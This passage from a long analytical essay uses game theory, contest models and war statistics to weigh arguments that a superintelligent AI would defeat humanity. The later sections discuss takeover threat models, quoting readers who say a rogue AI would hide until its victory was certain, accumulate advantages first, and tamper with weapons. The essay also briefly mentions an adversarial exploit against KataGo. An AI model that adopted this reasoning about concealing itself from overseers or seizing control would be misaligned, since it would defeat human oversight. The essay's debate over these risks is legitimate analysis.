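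The smaller machine can also react to its opponent's moves, which makes it harder to identify. Ben-Porath's larger machine goes through every machine the opponent might be using. It plays the best reply to one candidate until the opponent makes a move the candidate wouldn't, then tries another. There are about 10^24 possible machines with ten states, so the larger machine needs an enormous number of states to do this.

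Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found a way to win at matching pennies with far fewer states. A machine designed to win every round can ignore how its opponent behaves after winning, so many candidate opponents become equivalent. Makarov proved that about 2^n states, multiplied by some power of n, are enough to win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state machine, and that any machine that does this needs close to 2^n states. For n = 10, his argument gives a minimum of 990 states.

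The guarantee weakens gradually below that size. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that a machine with roughly 1.999^n states still wins nearly every round of matching pennies. A formula in the proof caps the larger machine's win rate when both machines are very large. A machine with m states has log₂ m bits of memory, and the cap depends on how that number compares with n.

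| Larger machine's memory in bits, as a share of n | Larger machine wins at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 100% |

The exponential gap is much less reassuring when measured in bits. A machine with 1,000 states has about ten bits of working memory, but an opponent needs just 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to record its list of tosses. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has 64 billion bits, so the "smaller" machine would need a fixed list of more than 64 billion tosses to avoid complete defeat by a phone that used all of them. In the theorem, a machine's size is the number of states it passes through. That leaves out the effort of writing its list, so size is a poor measure of which side is more intelligent.

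The exponential gap also depends on the machine's design staying secret. Makarov describes a well-known result that an opponent who knows everything about an n-state machine except its starting state needs at most n² states to win all but finitely many rounds. If n is 1,000, knowing the design reduces the requirement from about 2^1000 states to at most a million. The ring attacker had a similar advantage because it had access to KataGo's network.

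Finally, the larger machine needs time to learn the list. If the match lasts no more than n rounds, the smaller machine never reuses a toss, and even an opponent with unlimited memory wins only half the rounds on average. According to Neyman and Spencer, such an opponent wins nearly every round once the number of rounds is far greater than n log n. Neyman conjectured that the guarantee holds in matches much shorter than that, but he and Spencer listed this as unproved.

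### Players who remember only recent rounds

Ehud Lehrer found a similar result in 1988 for players with limited memory. One player's moves may depend only on the last n rounds, and the opponent's only on the last m(n) rounds. As Neyman states the theorem, if log m(n) / n → 0, the player with the shorter memory can guarantee at least the value of a single round in the limit.

A short memory can support a long sequence. Take the repeating pattern

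HHHTHTTT

A de Bruijn sequence of order three is a repeating pattern in which every possible run of three letters appears exactly once, counting runs that continue from the end back to the start. A player who follows it and remembers only their last three moves therefore always knows the next one. Similarly, a player who remembers 30 rounds can follow a pattern about a billion rounds long. Lehrer's result uses a random pattern long enough to defeat the opponent's memory but short enough that no run as long as the player's own memory is likely to occur twice.

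Neyman also proved that an opponent with unlimited memory gains nothing in the limit if the number of rounds is below a certain exponential function of n. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) later gave a formula for the value in terms of the game, its length and the players' memory.

Automaton size and recall length measure different abilities. Ben-Porath points out that an automaton can keep an important fact from long ago, while a player with bounded recall can use only recent events. Some strategies that seem simple would need an infinite memory of past rounds.

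### How much randomness is enough

All of these defences depend on an initial random choice, which may leave even a far larger opponent with almost no gain. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) examines what happens without randomness. Each side commits to a repeating pattern in advance, and the opponent may choose the best pattern against the player's. In matching pennies, a player limited to patterns of ten moves can't guarantee any wins against an opponent with the same limit, who can choose the pattern that beats the player's every time. With one extra move, the player can guarantee 5 wins in 11, or 45.5%.

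Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, calculate how much a given amount of randomness is worth against an opponent with no limits. They measure randomness as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 89% of the time has about half a bit. A strategy's strategic entropy is the most uncertainty about the course of play that any opposing strategy can produce.

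Suppose a player can use an average of half a bit of randomness per round in matching pennies. Tossing a coin that lands on one side 89% of the time uses that amount, but it guarantees winning only 11% of rounds, because the opponent always bets on the likelier side. The player does better by tossing a fair coin in half the rounds and making a fixed move in the others. The opponent wins all the fixed rounds, but the player wins half of the tosses, or 25% of all rounds.

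Neyman and Okada prove that mixing in this way is the best possible. Let U(g) be the most that a player can guarantee in one round with g bits of randomness, and let cav U be the lowest curve that lies on or above U and never bends upwards. Over n rounds, with an average of at most g bits per round, the player can't guarantee more than cav U(g), and the best guarantee falls short of that by at most 1/n times the difference between the game's value with randomness and without it. In matching pennies, cav U(g) is g/2 for up to one bit, so a player with a tenth of a bit per round can guarantee 5%.

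An opponent with limited computing power is easier to hold off. A computer can stretch a short secret random key into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the key. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich, 2011) shows that when players have realistic limits on running time and few random bits, both can play nearly optimally if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and modern encryption relies on them. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if none exist, an efficient opponent can predict a player with these limits noticeably better than chance.

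Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. If they exist, a person with a laptop and a 128-bit key could hold off an opponent with vastly more computing power, as long as the opponent couldn't search through about 3 × 10^38 keys or find a flaw in the method. A person who can toss a real coin every round needs neither the laptop nor the key, and Neyman notes that a machine allowed to randomise during play needs only a single state.

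### Which conditions hold in chess and in open conflict

Although chess has fixed rules and known results, randomizing doesn't give a weaker player the easy guarantees it gives in matching pennies. Nothing on the board is hidden, so choosing at random between two bad moves still produces a bad move. Random openings can make it harder for an opponent to prepare, but they don't help an amateur against Stockfish, which can win without preparing.

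The automata theorems don't cover an amateur's main problem either. In Ben-Porath's model, limiting a machine's size restricts what it can remember between rounds, but even the smallest machine can make any move within a round. If each round were a whole game of chess and each "move" a complete plan for playing it, both sides in the model could play perfect chess. Ben-Porath also leaves aside how players find a good strategy, which is easy in matching pennies but almost the whole difficulty in chess.

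In a conflict outside games, the two sides may not know all the options. A guarantee calculated for one list of moves can fail if the opponent has a move that isn't on it. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a coin will lose every round if the opponent can see the result through a hidden camera. A more capable opponent is presumably more likely to think of the camera. Each side may also be wrong about what the other wants. That matters less for a minimax guarantee, which holds even if the opponent's only aim is to cause harm, but a player still has to know how good or bad each outcome would be for themselves.

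Private randomness is easy to obtain outside games and is useful when a choice stays secret until it's too late for the opponent to respond. If a guard picks patrol times by rolling dice, a genius can't predict them any better than an ordinary thief can. Randomness gives little protection to a slow and visible project, such as building a factory, because the opponent can see it and respond.

Long repetition is probably the least realistic condition. A guaranteed average of one half is acceptable over a thousand small rounds, but in a single decisive round it means a 50% chance of losing everything. Real conflicts can also include moves that end them permanently, which can remove the protection against a moderately larger opponent.

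Neyman gives the example of the Big Match. In every round, one player secretly picks left or right, and a challenger either waits or stops the game. A challenger who waits scores 1 if the pick was left and 0 if it was right, and play continues. A challenger who stops scores 1 if the pick was right and 0 if it was left, and receives that same score in every later round. Without limits on the players, the value is one half. But Mor Amitai showed in 1989 that a challenger whose machine is larger by only a polynomial factor can raise the value to 1. The same size advantage would gain the challenger nothing in the limit in matching pennies.

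Even when every condition holds, the weaker side can guarantee only the value of the game, which can be very low. Someone with one guess among ten boxes can guarantee only a 10% chance of being right by randomising, and in Colonel Blotto the value for the side with fewer troops may be well below one half.

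## Contests between sides with unequal resources

A side can be weaker without being less skilled if it has fewer soldiers, less money or fewer computers. Economists describe such conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the resources each commits. They apply these formulas to lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying and wars. The two most common have the same form as the rating formulas used in chess.

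### Ratios and differences

The economist Gordon Tullock used the ratio form in his work on how interest groups compete for government favours. If one side commits x and the other commits y,

chance that the first side wins = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m sets how much an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning. When m is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with resources in place of strengths. For other values, it is the power law Neumann and Gros fitted to AlphaZero, with m as their exponent.

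Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides instead:

chance that the first side wins = 1 / (1 + e^(c(y − x)))

If x and y are Elo ratings and c is 0.00576, the difference form is Elo's logistic formula. The ratio form becomes the difference form when you replace resources with their logarithms, just as ratings are logarithms of strengths. But if x and y are numbers of soldiers, the two forms give very different predictions. In the table, m is 2 and c is 0.0139, so that the two forms agree in the first row.

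| Weaker side | Stronger side | Weaker side's chance, ratio form | Weaker side's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20% | about 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 45% | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 20% |

Hirshleifer points out that the 20% in the last row can also be a share of the prize. It would look absurd as the chance of winning a war without an army. A country that surrenders doesn't always lose everything, because the victor has to find and seize what it wants, which takes resources even without resistance. He thinks the ratio form suits battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and tired victors. That is a reasonable guess, but he doesn't test it.

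### What the axioms settle

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from general assumptions. The most important is that the odds between two sides don't depend on who else is competing. Suppose three companies have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning a contract. If the third withdraws, the first company's odds against the second must still be 5 to 3, so its chance rises to 62.5%.

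*Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) restates the result. If this assumption holds and more effort always improves a side's chance of winning until it is certain to win, then each side has a strength that depends only on its own effort, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, so odds multiply along a chain of opponents.

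One more assumption determines how resources translate into strength. If doubling everybody's resources changes nobody's chance of winning, strength must be a power of resources, which gives the ratio form. If giving everybody the same extra amount changes nobody's chance, strength must grow exponentially with resources, which gives the difference form. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference forms, some of which also leave everybody's chances unchanged when all resources double.

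The first assumption can easily fail in a real conflict. If the third company had been poaching only the second company's engineers, its withdrawal would change the odds between the other two. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, mention research suggesting that the assumption fails in many real contests.

### Nobody can look up m

The axioms don't determine the value of m, which greatly affects the weaker side's chances. A side with a tenth of its opponent's resources has a 24% chance of winning if m is 0.5, but only 1 chance in 100,001 if m is 5.

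The exponent m can be interpreted as a measure of luck. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues describe a distribution for that factor that gives exactly the ratio form, with a smaller m when the factor varies more. The outcome approaches pure chance as m approaches zero, and the side that commits more effort becomes certain to win as m grows without limit.

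We can derive m from theory if we know enough about how the contest works. In 2003 Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe studied research contests in which each company runs independent experiments and the best result wins. For these contests m is 1. Jones used the same model, in which the highest random number wins, to explain his Hex results. The model doesn't apply if one company's experiments are better than another's, or if a company's experiments all fail for the same reason.

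Otherwise m has to be estimated from data, and there are few good estimates. Effort is hard to observe, so researchers substitute quantities such as casualties or numbers of soldiers. Effort also changes with how the contest is going. In basketball, a team with a big lead late in the game often rests its best players, so one study described by Jia and colleagues left out games with a lead of 20 points or more after three quarters.

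The shape of the curve is uncertain. Jia and colleagues consider the ratio form, the logistic difference form and the normal curve "practically indistinguishable with data", although the three forms have quite different theoretical consequences. Sung-Ha Hwang, who fitted several forms to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, also reports no consensus about which is more plausible. Chess has the same problem, even though it has far more games to study and much better records.

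### Dividing forces between battlefields

The formulas so far treat a conflict as a single contest. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their forces among n battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in 2006. If the weaker side has a fraction r of the stronger side's forces, it wins r/2 of the battlefields on average, so a side with forces half as large as its opponent's wins a quarter of them.

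The stronger side makes its force at each battlefield equally likely to be anything from zero to twice its average. Each soldier the weaker side sends then raises its chance of winning there by the same amount, up to that maximum, so no plan wins it more than r/2 of the battlefields on average. The weaker side can secure r/2 by abandoning battlefields at random and matching the stronger side's spread of forces on the rest. With half the stronger side's forces, it abandons half the battlefields and wins half of the others on average. The difficult part is keeping each plan within the player's total force, a condition that *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* spells out.

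The r/2 rule has a limit. Roberson's later correction, *Errata* (Roberson, 2010), says that r must be greater than 2/n. For somewhat smaller forces, down to r = 1/(n − 1), the weaker side's expected share is

2/n − 2/(n²r)

With ten battlefields, a side with a fifth of its opponent's forces expects to win 10% of them, but a side with a ninth expects to win only 2%. A side with a tenth wins none if ties go to the stronger side, because the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire force on every battlefield. With 100 battlefields, a side with a tenth of its opponent's forces would expect to win 5%. A heavily outnumbered side therefore benefits when the conflict is spread over many battlefields.

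A side's expected share of the battlefields can differ from its chance of winning the war. Suppose the war goes to whoever wins a majority of battlefields, and one side has twice the other's forces. If the stronger side spreads its forces evenly, the weaker side needs more than half of the stronger side's total force to win a majority, and it has exactly half. Its chance of winning the war is therefore zero, although it could expect to win a quarter of the battlefields in the ordinary game.

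The stronger side would be wrong to spread its forces evenly if every battlefield counted separately. On nine battlefields, an opponent with half as many forces could concentrate on four and win them all, taking 44% of the battlefields instead of 25%. The stronger side's best plan and the weaker side's prospects therefore depend on what counts as winning.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battles fought with long-range weapons. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, a larger army both fires more shots and has more people to absorb the losses. For armies of A and B soldiers with effectiveness α and β per soldier, the losses are

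dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes their right-hand sides equal, so this quantity never changes during the battle:

αA² − βB²

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting strength is its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of its size, and the stronger army still has soldiers when the other has none. An army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to be evenly matched, and one outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective. When 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality to the end, 1,732 of the larger army survive.

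In other models, better quality offsets a larger disadvantage in numbers. Under Lanchester's linear law for hand-to-hand combat, in which each soldier fights one opponent at a time, a side whose soldiers are twice as effective can match a side with twice as many. The same is true in the ratio form for any m, if effectiveness multiplies resources.

Under the square law, the smaller army also does better if the larger one is divided. If the 2,000 soldiers arrive in four groups of 500, the 1,000 can concentrate on one group at a time. The squares of the group sizes add up to 4 × 500², which equals 1,000², so the armies are evenly matched.

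Because Lanchester's equations contain no luck, Hirshleifer treats them as the ratio form with an infinite m. To add luck, suppose every soldier still standing is equally likely to score the next hit. One soldier against two must hit first (a chance of 1/3) and then win an even duel (1/2), so his chance of winning is 1 in 6. Two soldiers beat four 8% of the time, and five beat ten 1.2% of the time. The disadvantage is two to one in all three fights, but these chances correspond to an m of 2.3, 3.5 and 6.3, so m depends on the size of the armies even when the weapons and rules are the same.

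### One disadvantage, several answers

The table compares the models for a side with half or a tenth of its opponent's resources and equal quality.

| Model | Half the resources | A tenth of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 33% chance of winning | 9.1% |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 20% chance of winning | 1.0% |
| Ratio form, m = 5 | 3% chance of winning | 0.001% |
| Colonel Blotto, more than 20 battlefields | 25% of the battlefields | 5% of the battlefields |
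| Lanchester's square law | Certain defeat | Certain defeat |

If one side has twice the other's resources, and more resources never hurt, the weaker side's chance of winning is somewhere between zero and one half. A more precise estimate requires knowing how resources affect the outcome of that particular conflict.

### Wars between unequal powers

Wars provide some evidence about how much resources matter. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) covers wars since 1800 between very unequal powers. It includes a war if the stronger side's population multiplied by the size of its armed forces was at least ten times the same product for the weaker side. (Arreguín-Toft described this as five to one because he halved the stronger side's product to allow for its commitments elsewhere.) His 2005 book of the same name covers 200 such wars up to 2003, and the weaker side won 28.5% of them.

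We can check the ratio form against these results. At a disadvantage of ten to one or worse, the weaker side's chance should be at most 1 / (1 + 10^m), so each win rate sets an upper limit on m.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Upper limit on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 0.87 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 0.59 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 0.27 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | Below zero |

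An m below zero would mean that more power made a side less likely to win. With only 43 wars in the last period, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 66%, so a small positive m is still possible. But the rise since the early nineteenth century is much too large to be chance, and no single value of m fits all four periods well.

Part of the reason m is so low is that Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying population by armed forces. A country 3.2 times as large as its opponent in both is therefore ten times as powerful by his measure. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces, and he puts the ratio of their power at 49 to 1, even after halving. Taking the square root of the product would double the limits in the table, but the last one would still be below zero.

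Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article also makes the weaker side look more successful than it was, because he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. This is like scoring a draw in chess as a win for the weaker player.

His sample also has selection problems. He includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so a country that gives in at once never appears as a defeat. This probably inflates the weaker side's win rate. Other omissions may lower it. Strong countries presumably avoid some wars they expect to lose, and he leaves out wars in which the forces became much more equal along the way, some of which the weaker side may have won by finding allies. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

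### Strategy and stakes

Arreguín-Toft argues that strategy matters more than power. He distinguishes direct strategies, which attack or resist the enemy's armed forces, from indirect ones, which try to break the enemy's will. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is deliberate violence against civilians. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the wars. When they used opposite kinds, the weaker side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years when the strategies matched.

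He also uses this pattern to explain why weaker sides win more often than they used to, but it can explain only a small part of the rise. The share of wars with opposite strategies increased from 5.9% in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998. If the win rates for each type of war had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the weaker side's overall win rate from about 26% to 33%, but the actual rate rose from 12% to 51%.

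The classification also involves judgement. More than a fifth of the wars contained several combinations of strategies, and Arreguín-Toft assigned each of these wars a single combination. When one combination followed another, he used the last, which may depend on how the war was going. In Vietnam the combinations overlapped, and he classified the strategies as opposite on balance. He also acknowledges that many records of civil and colonial wars are incomplete and that the statistics show only a correlation.

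An older explanation, by the political scientist Andrew Mack, is that the weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side isn't. Suppose that, in a contest model with m equal to 1, each side chooses its effort to maximise the value of the prize times its chance of winning, minus the cost of the effort. Each side's effort is then proportional to how much it values the prize. A side that values victory four times as much as its opponent puts in four times the effort and wins 80% of the time, provided it has the resources. A great power's total resources may therefore be a poor guide to what it will commit to a distant war.

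Unequal stakes matter even more in the difference form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66, and the second commits nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. In the ratio form with m at 1, the first side would commit 64 and the second 16, giving the second a 20% chance.

Arreguín-Toft objects that a powerful country may care a great deal about a small war. Britain fought two small Boer republics in South Africa because it thought the security of its whole empire was at stake. He adds that differences in stakes don't explain why weaker sides have become more successful over time.

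### Fewer resources, equal skill

In this record, "weak" means having fewer people and soldiers, and many of the weaker sides were at least as skilled as their opponents. North Vietnam's leaders studied their early battles against American units and concluded that they would usually lose such battles. They told their troops to get so close to the Americans that the Americans couldn't use aircraft or artillery without hitting their own soldiers, and they moved more of their resources into guerrilla war.

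A side with fewer resources but equal skill can look for a way of fighting in which resources matter less. A less skilled side is worse at finding one, and its opponent is better at preventing it. The 28.5% win rate therefore doesn't measure a less skilled side's chances, just as titotal's results with an extra queen don't measure his chances in a normal game.

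## The argument from games to a far more intelligent adversary

Wars between unequal powers show how a side with fewer people and soldiers fares. Some writers on AI worry about a different imbalance, in which people begin with nearly all the resources but face a far more intelligent machine. Their argument that people would lose often starts with chess.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The comparison with chess bears only on the second question.

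### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine playing against Stockfish 17. They couldn't predict its moves without being able to play at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. They think that, similarly, as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

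This is their answer to critics who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. Robert Miles gives a similar answer with his example of an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles thinks it is pointless to discuss the details of a fight between an AI and humanity.

People can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves, because they have seen the results of many games and know that both sides start with equal armies. If Stockfish had only a king, they would predict just as confidently that it would lose, and they still couldn't predict its moves. So the prediction depends on past results and the starting position, and there are no past results for a conflict with a superintelligence.

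Yudkowsky makes the case at greater length in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master, Mr. Assi. A young woman named Tessa looks up the numbers and tells him he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance against a player rated 2400. Humman objects that one number can't describe a chess player, since everyone is better at some things and worse at others.

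Tessa gives a good informal explanation of why ratings work. A full description of a player would list how likely they are to make each legal move in every possible position. If you compared two players this way, the better player's likely move would be stronger in most positions, though not all. Tessa supposes, for illustration, that 90% of these small differences favor the same player. A single number predicts results well because most of the differences are in the same player's favor.

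The conversation then turns to AI. Humman denies that anything could be truly smarter than a person, just as he denies that Assi is truly better at chess. Tessa replies that, by the same reasoning, people would be no smarter than squirrels. This is a strong answer to someone who thinks no mind can be superior to another, and a commenter says some experts at AI companies argue much like Humman. But Humman never raises the harder objection that a superior mind can still lose because of its position.

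### Confidence without a number

None of these proponents applies a probability from chess to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares give no number on their page, and neither does Miles in titotal's account. Tessa says that Assi would beat Humman at chess "as close to every time as makes no difference", and adds that a superintelligence might not need to win every contest to take over the world. The 1 in 1.3 million figure comes from titotal, who is arguing against Miles. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives odds only for a match with Carlsen, and concludes that an AI could take over without being better than people at everything.

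*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) comes closer to a numerical claim by using rating gaps to model how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one.

Some people hold extremely high probabilities of disaster. In the comments on the parable, one reader wants a short explanation of why a probability above 95%, or even 99.99%, can be reasonable. But this reader has in mind a justification based on a detailed understanding of the situation rather than a rating formula.

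A confident prediction that the stronger side will win is compatible with a wide range of skill gaps. On the logistic curve, a 95% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 510 points, 99% to 800 and 99.9% to 1,200. Proponents may not need a more exact estimate, because a 95% chance of losing everything would already be a good reason not to start the game.

### What the argument has to assume

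To get from chess to a specific small chance for humanity, someone has to assume that:

- the difference in intelligence corresponds to a very large rating gap;
- the rating formula is still accurate at that gap;
- the conflict resembles chess in its starting position, its fixed rules and its decisive result;
- people can't make up the difference with resources, allies or tools.

The ranking claim doesn't need the formula. It needs only an advantage in intelligence large enough to outweigh everything on the other side.

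These are mostly assumptions about machines that don't exist yet, which may be why the debate is so hard to settle. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and judged that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The speakers mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, but the assumptions above are also mostly about the future.

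### Whether complexity helps the smarter side

Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small disturbances grow, there is less information to base predictions on, and numbers and positions start to decide the outcome. A commenter on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests the opposite. A superior player has no way to win at noughts and crosses, but has a lot of room to use their skill in chess and more in Go, so a domain with even richer strategies might favour the smarter side further.

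A game can be complex because it has many possible strategies or because it involves chance and hidden information. A bigger board gives players more to be good at, and in Jones's Hex experiments it widened the range between random and perfect play. In poker and backgammon, which have hidden cards or dice, ratings are much closer together than in chess. A real conflict has far more possible strategies than Go and far more chance than a board game. Nobody has measured which of these matters more, so there is no way to convert a difference in intelligence into a rating gap for such a conflict.

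In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman think that how much greater intelligence helps depends on how far ahead a plan has to reach. A much better engineer designs a much better bridge. But when a plan has to work for years and depends on how many people react, even the best forecasts become no better than simple rules of thumb, and extra intelligence stops helping.

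Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged only 0.85, although they earned three times as much as the doctors, and members of parliament averaged 0.7. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

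This is fairly weak evidence about a superintelligence. Companies and voters also look for other qualities, and many of the highest scorers probably prefer other careers. The data also can't show what would happen far above the human range. One reader objects that an AI needs only one long-range plan to work, so showing that most such plans would fail isn't enough.

Part of their case is also out of date. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and they could say that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since had substantial success beyond them.

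### What chaos puts out of reach

Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, make the argument about prediction more precise. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at size ε, doubles every T days and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size δ, the forecast lasts for

T × log₂(δ/ε) days

Reducing the starting error by a factor of a thousand therefore extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times, or about 20 days if errors doubled every two days. Weather simulations are currently useful for about ten days, after which historical averages for the same place do better. No amount of intelligence can remove the starting error completely, because quantum physics limits how exactly anyone can measure the present.

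Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence might find it hard to control a person precisely over a long time.

Several commenters reply that intelligence is useful for more than prediction. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they can prepare for whatever comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in places where the flippers can control it. One commenter sees chaos as an opportunity, because a tiny push can have a large effect on a chaotic system. Another answers that the manipulator's influence also becomes unpredictable, so it would have to keep pushing. This commenter adds that people who watch closely could correct the effects with much less intelligence.

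Chess supports the commenters to some extent. Stockfish's moves hold up against the best replies, so it can win without predicting what its opponent will do. A limit on prediction therefore doesn't necessarily limit a player's chance of winning. But if the result depends heavily on events neither side can foresee or control, chaos should flatten the curve of win probability against skill gap, much as dice do in backgammon.

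### The formula at that distance

Even a known rating gap wouldn't give a reliable win probability. No games show which curve holds for a gap as large as the one between titotal and Stockfish, and KataGo's defeats by a beginner-level program show that the weaker side can sometimes win despite a very large gap.

Yudkowsky's own account of ratings allows for exceptions, since Tessa says only that results are mostly transitive, most of the time. She accepts that other international masters might find and exploit Assi's weaknesses, but she doubts that Humman could, and she expects people facing a superintelligence to be in Humman's position. Her answer is sensible unless people can practise on earlier versions of the machine, as the attackers did with KataGo.

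Uncertainty about the formula affects the estimated odds much more than it affects which side is favored. Suppose the formula gives the weaker side a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning, and someone is 99% sure that the formula applies but thinks the chance would be 10% if it doesn't. The weaker side's overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the formula is wrong. That is about 1,300 times the calculated figure, but the stronger side still wins 99.9% of the time.

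### Unequal armies

Hoel and titotal's main criticism concerns the starting position. Hoel points out that even a weak player would beat a superintelligence that had only a king and pawns. He compares a lone AI fighting humanity to a player of the computer game StarCraft who starts with a single worker when the opponent's bases already cover the map. He also thinks that great human players would consistently beat a superintelligent StarCraft player with a 30-second head start, but he cites no games that test this.

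A rogue AI might begin in an even worse position than the one titotal gave Stockfish. The world's armies could combine against it, and it would depend on people for its electricity and computers. He admits that his games can't show how large an advantage people would need. A 30% advantage in numbers would be far too small, since generals have beaten much larger armies.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates the size of this kind of advantage in chess. It rates AlphaZero at about 3500, values a pawn at about 200 rating points, and infers that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win almost every game. Nakamura's drawn match against Leela, which played without its queen, suggests that this calculation is too simple. Still, there is certainly some handicap that no engine could overcome, and the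 dispute is about whether humanity's advantage is that large.

Nobody can count the pieces in such a conflict. A piece also helps only if its owner can use it, as titotal found with his extra rook.

### Rules that nobody has written down

In chess, both players know every legal move. The laws of physics also apply to everyone, and the same post argues that a superintelligence's inventions would therefore look fairly familiar. Its power plants, for example, would need an energy source and obey the same efficiency limits as ours. The post cites AlphaZero as evidence, because it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret way to win. Experts can follow most of its moves.

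But knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell us everything that can be built. Tessa gives the example of modern AI algorithms, some of which could have done useful work on the computers of 2001 if anyone had thought of them. Those algorithms were like legal moves that nobody knew about. A commenter on the post also notes that Go looks different from chess. AlphaZero's familiar openings may therefore be better evidence of how well people already understood chess than of how surprising a superior player can be.

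A conflict may also have no clear end. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that new technology always leads to countermeasures, and that this contest continues for many rounds. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, however, says that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

How much protection a good record gives depends on whether the defender can recover from a failure. Suppose people have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt by an AI to seize power. That is an excellent record if they can recover from a failure, but if one failure is final, they have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 independent attempts. Adding rounds to a match favours the side more likely to win each round if the match goes to whoever wins the most rounds, but it favours the attacker if the defender's first loss ends the match, even if the attacker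 usually loses.

### Choosing when the game begins

Most replies to titotal challenge his assumption that people would discover a rogue AI early. One reader argues that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence, and another argues that a superintelligence would hide until it had guaranteed its victory. In chess terms, the stronger player would choose when to start and could collect extra pieces beforehand.

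A commenter on Hoel's essay thinks people are more likely to hand over their material advantage than to have it seized. They would let AI systems make more and more decisions until nobody could manage without them, so the AI would hold the advantage before any open conflict began. Readers also doubt that the missile titotal mentions would stay under human control. One thinks an AI could interfere with its guidance system, and another thinks the AI might launch it.

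These replies weaken the argument from resources considerably, but hiding is also risky for the AI. If people have a 2% chance of noticing it each month, they have a 52% chance of noticing it within three years, and they can use that time to improve their defences and build other AI systems. An AI that waits until it is certain to win may therefore wait too long. It might hide so well that the monthly chance is almost zero, but that is a further assumption about its abilities, and we can't use chess to test it because both players see the whole board.

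### People who bring their own engine

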